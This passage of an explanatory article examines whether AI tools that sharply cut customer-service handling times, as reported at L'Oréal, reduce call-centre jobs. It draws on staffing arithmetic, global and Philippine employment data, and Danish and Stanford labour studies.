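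Cases may increase without any effort by the company, because when help is quick and pleasant, people ask about things they would otherwise have worked out themselves or ignored. A growing business also gets more questions. L'Oréal's online sales have grown by 18% since January 2026, almost twice as fast as the market, according to ABC Bourse. Even if its North American cases grew by 18% every year, they would take more than six years to reach 2.8 times their present number, the point at which the original advisers would be fully occupied again. Growth alone is therefore unlikely to fill the time saved any time soon. The company would also have to spend more time on each customer, give advisers other work or employ fewer of them.

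Live chats and phone calls are a further complication because customers arrive at random and expect an immediate answer. Suppose 60 customers an hour start a chat and the company wants to answer 80% of them within 20 seconds. Call centres commonly calculate staffing with a formula by the Danish engineer Agner Erlang. By that formula, if advisers handle one chat at a time, the company needs ten advisers when chats last seven minutes and five when they last two and a half. Handling time falls by 64% but staffing by only half, because a small team needs proportionally more slack for moments when several customers write at once. The share of time advisers are busy drops from 70% to 50%.

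This matters more if each of the 25 brands has its own small team. A brand with one adviser on duty at a time still needs that adviser, however fast they become. Combining the teams would solve the problem, and an assistant that covers every brand's procedures makes this easier. Emails don't require the same spare capacity, since advisers can answer them when the chats are quiet.

Companies can also reduce staff without dismissing anyone, because many people leave customer service jobs every year. If 30% of the advisers left annually and the company replaced none of them, the imaginary department would shrink from 117 people to 42 in just under three years. The people affected would be those who would have applied for those jobs.

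A company that outsources its customer service may save money without changing its own headcount. If it pays its contractor by the hour, it benefits as soon as cases get shorter. If it pays a fixed price per case, the contractor keeps the saving until they negotiate a new price, and the contractor decides whose hours to cut.

Companies can use some of the time saved for selling. Benioff said that Salesforce had failed to call back more than 100 million potential customers over 26 years because it didn't have enough people, and that AI agents now contact them. Similarly, an adviser at a cosmetics company could solve a delivery problem and then help the customer choose a foundation.

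### What L'Oréal has disclosed about its advisers

L'Oréal has described its aims for its advisers, but it doesn't say on its project pages how many work for the 25 North American brands, whether it employs them itself or how their number has changed. Without that information, nobody outside the company can calculate how the 64% cut in handling time affects jobs.

L'Oréal's public statements suggest that it will keep people in customer service. The company expects "the human touch" to become more important than ever, and its web page about its AI services, *Beauty Conversations*, says the technology "doesn't replace the human voice; it sharpens it". Neither statement is a commitment about employment, because a company could keep people in every difficult conversation and still employ half as many of them.

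L'Oréal's commercial plans are more informative. CIO's *Improving CX with AI*, the page about Sprinklr's AI, describes customer care at L'Oréal as changing from a cost centre into a key part of the company's consumer strategy. Managers try to keep a cost centre small, but they may expand a department that brings in sales. Salesforce likewise advertises new revenue as one purpose of L'Oréal's project, and Barclays has the impression that the group prefers to reinvest its AI savings in supporting sales. However, L'Oréal could do that by spending the money on advertising instead of keeping advisers.

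BFM Bourse's *L'Oréal vers des suppressions de postes au sein de trois marques américaines* reports that L'Oréal is considering job cuts at three American brands in its luxury division. Kiehl's and YSL Beauty belong to the same division, but there is no good reason yet to link the possible cuts to the AI tools. A cosmetics brand employs people in marketing, sales and shops as well as customer service, and a company may cut jobs at a brand simply because the brand is selling less.

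### Call centre jobs around the world

Employment data cover many more workers than one company's report and don't depend on anyone choosing to report a success, but they reflect the combined effect of everything that happened to the industry.

Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, shows the clearest decline. Revelio Labs, a company that estimates workforces mainly from online professional profiles, put the number of call centre workers worldwide 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Of the 70 quarterly readings since 2009, only the latest eight were lower than a year earlier, and the most recent fall was the steepest.

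A drop of 5.3% in more than two years is small beside a 64% cut in handling time. If every call centre had achieved L'Oréal's result, kept the same volume of cases and reduced its staff in proportion, almost two thirds of the jobs would have gone. On the same assumptions, a 64% cut in handling time for one twelfth of the world's call centre work would produce the entire decline. The global figure is therefore compatible with large changes at a few companies and little change at the rest.

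The decline started in high-income countries as AI chatbots spread, but that doesn't prove the chatbots caused it. Companies hired people to answer extra questions during the pandemic's online shopping boom, so some reduction afterwards was likely anyway. Revelio Labs offers stronger evidence by comparing call centres with other office work. In middle-income countries, call centre employment tracked employment in other office and administrative jobs until ChatGPT came out. Since then it has stalled or fallen while other white-collar employment has kept growing. A general recession would have hurt both groups, so something specific to call centres must be part of the explanation. AI fits well, but so would ordinary self-service apps, or American and European companies moving work back to their own countries.

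Only 10.8% of call centre workers who change jobs in these countries move into technical support, customer success (helping business customers get more out of a product) or software and data work, where median pay is 7% to 13% higher. Half move to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for lower pay. The figures include people who left by choice, so they don't measure what happens to workers who lose their jobs to AI.

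Large call centre operators expect further savings. TP, a French company formerly called Teleperformance, aims to save 150 to 170 million euros a year through AI and other cost cuts, which is less than 2% of its annual revenue of about ten billion euros. The chief executive of TaskUs, an American competitor, has said that AI agents could cut the cost of customer support by 25% to 50%. Much of the gap may be because TP's target is a plan for a whole company, while the TaskUs figure is a forecast of what the technology could do.

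The Philippines, one of the two largest outsourcing countries, was still adding jobs in 2025. According to *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), an opinion article in The Straits Times by the economist JC Punongbayan, the country's contact centres and business process firms added about 60,000 workers that year, a 3.7% increase that brought the total to 1.68 million. The numbers come from the industry's own association, which wants to attract clients and has little reason to announce a decline.

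Punongbayan cautions against reading too much into these totals, since employment could have grown even faster without AI and a company can remove some jobs while creating others. The association once hoped that the wider outsourcing industry would grow from 1.9 million workers to 2.5 million by 2028, which would take growth of 9.6% a year. Its best case is now 2.14 million, or about 4% a year. That is close to last year's growth, so Punongbayan thinks the old target may simply have been too ambitious. American proposals to discourage companies from sending call centre work abroad could also hold back hiring, whatever effect AI has.

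Other reports disagree about AI's effect on outsourcing. Sellers (2026), in *AI was supposed to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't*, contrasts the growth in the Philippines with OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's prediction that customer support jobs would be "totally gone". In the Fortune article *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor*, Rogelberg quotes Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, as saying that the technology expected to shrink the industry "is fueling its expansion". But CNA's *Outsourcing jobs in Philippines and India come under threat* (2026) reports that automation has begun to replace some of outsourcing workers' tasks in both countries.

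Part of this conflict arises because the sources measure different things. Slok describes overseas call centres that serve American companies, while Revelio Labs covers the whole world. If a bank in Ohio closes a centre with 500 workers and its contractor in Manila hires 400, employment rises in the Philippines but falls by 100 worldwide. AI might encourage such moves, because an assistant that supplies the right answer helps a new worker abroad more than someone who has served the same customers for ten years. The Philippine figures also stop at the end of 2025, before the steepest global fall.

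Revelio Labs found that call centre employment had stalled or fallen in middle-income countries too, which is still hard to reconcile with growth in the Philippines, whose 1.68 million workers ought to weigh heavily in that group. One possible explanation is that the Philippine total includes back-office work such as bookkeeping for foreign clients. Another is that online profiles represent the industry poorly, because many of its workers are young and may not have a profile. The difference between 3.7% growth and a slight decline is small enough for either to matter.

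The investment bank Goldman Sachs reported in August 2026 that, since the second half of 2022, job growth had slowed most in the industries most exposed to AI automation, especially in call centres and entry-level jobs. In the Korean news article *신입사원·콜센터가 위험하다*, 이 (2026) notes that the pattern was clearest in Germany, Australia and the United States. However, ChatGPT only came out at the end of November 2022, and central banks were raising interest rates quickly at the time. If the exposed industries are also those hurt most by expensive borrowing, the same pattern would appear without AI.

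### Pay, hours and young workers

In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard came closer to isolating the effect of AI. They surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations, including customer support, and linked the answers to official records of pay and working hours. They could then compare how pay and hours changed after ChatGPT came out for workers whose employers had encouraged them to use chatbots and workers whose employers had not.

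"Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects", a study of Danish workers, found that AI chatbots had no significant effect on earnings or recorded hours. The estimates were precise enough to rule out an average change of more than about 1%. Workers who used chatbots reported saving about 3% of their time. Danish employers can hire and dismiss people fairly easily, so strict employment law probably doesn't explain the lack of change.

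The study is good evidence that general chatbots had not changed pay or hours by 2024, but much weaker evidence about L'Oréal in 2026. A worker who pastes an email into a chatbot saves a few minutes a day, and saving 3% of everybody's time gives even a company that wants to cut jobs little room to do so. L'Oréal's assistant works inside the company's own systems, and the reported 64% saving is more than 20 times as large.

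*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford, examines American payroll records from ADP, which processes wages for millions of people. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI, including customer service, fell by 13% relative to less exposed jobs. Older workers in the same occupations had no similar decline. The economists compared workers within the same companies, so the result can't be due simply to struggling firms employing more people in exposed jobs.

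A newer Stanford study, using payroll data through June 2026, again found young workers in exposed occupations falling behind. The Straits Times reports that weaker hiring accounted for most of the difference and that the researchers call their results descriptive, not causal. The difference may have other causes, such as companies hiring too many young people during the pandemic.

The Danish study and the American findings mostly cover different people, which may be why they seem to contradict each other. Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed people who had jobs, and their pay and hours barely changed. The American losses fall largely on people companies never hired. An employer that lets its team shrink as people leave would produce both results, with steady pay for the advisers who stay and fewer openings for 22-year-olds.

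Studies of the whole economy would probably miss job losses in customer service. Punongbayan cites a June 2026 assessment by the Budget Lab at Yale that found no clear relationship between AI use and changes in American employment or unemployment. The United States has roughly 2.8 million customer service representatives among some 160 million workers. If one in ten of those representatives lost their jobs and found no other work, total employment would fall by less than 0.2%, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary monthly changes.

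The hiring data are harder to reconcile with the field experiments, in which AI assistance helped beginners most. Software that brings beginners up to standard within weeks could lead companies to hire more of them, but it could also reduce the number they need. If a beginner with an assistant can handle far more cases and the number of cases stays the same, the company needs fewer beginners. It may also send the simplest cases, which it used to give new recruits, to an AI agent. Punongbayan recommends paid apprenticeships because an industry that stops training beginners will eventually run short of people who can handle difficult cases.
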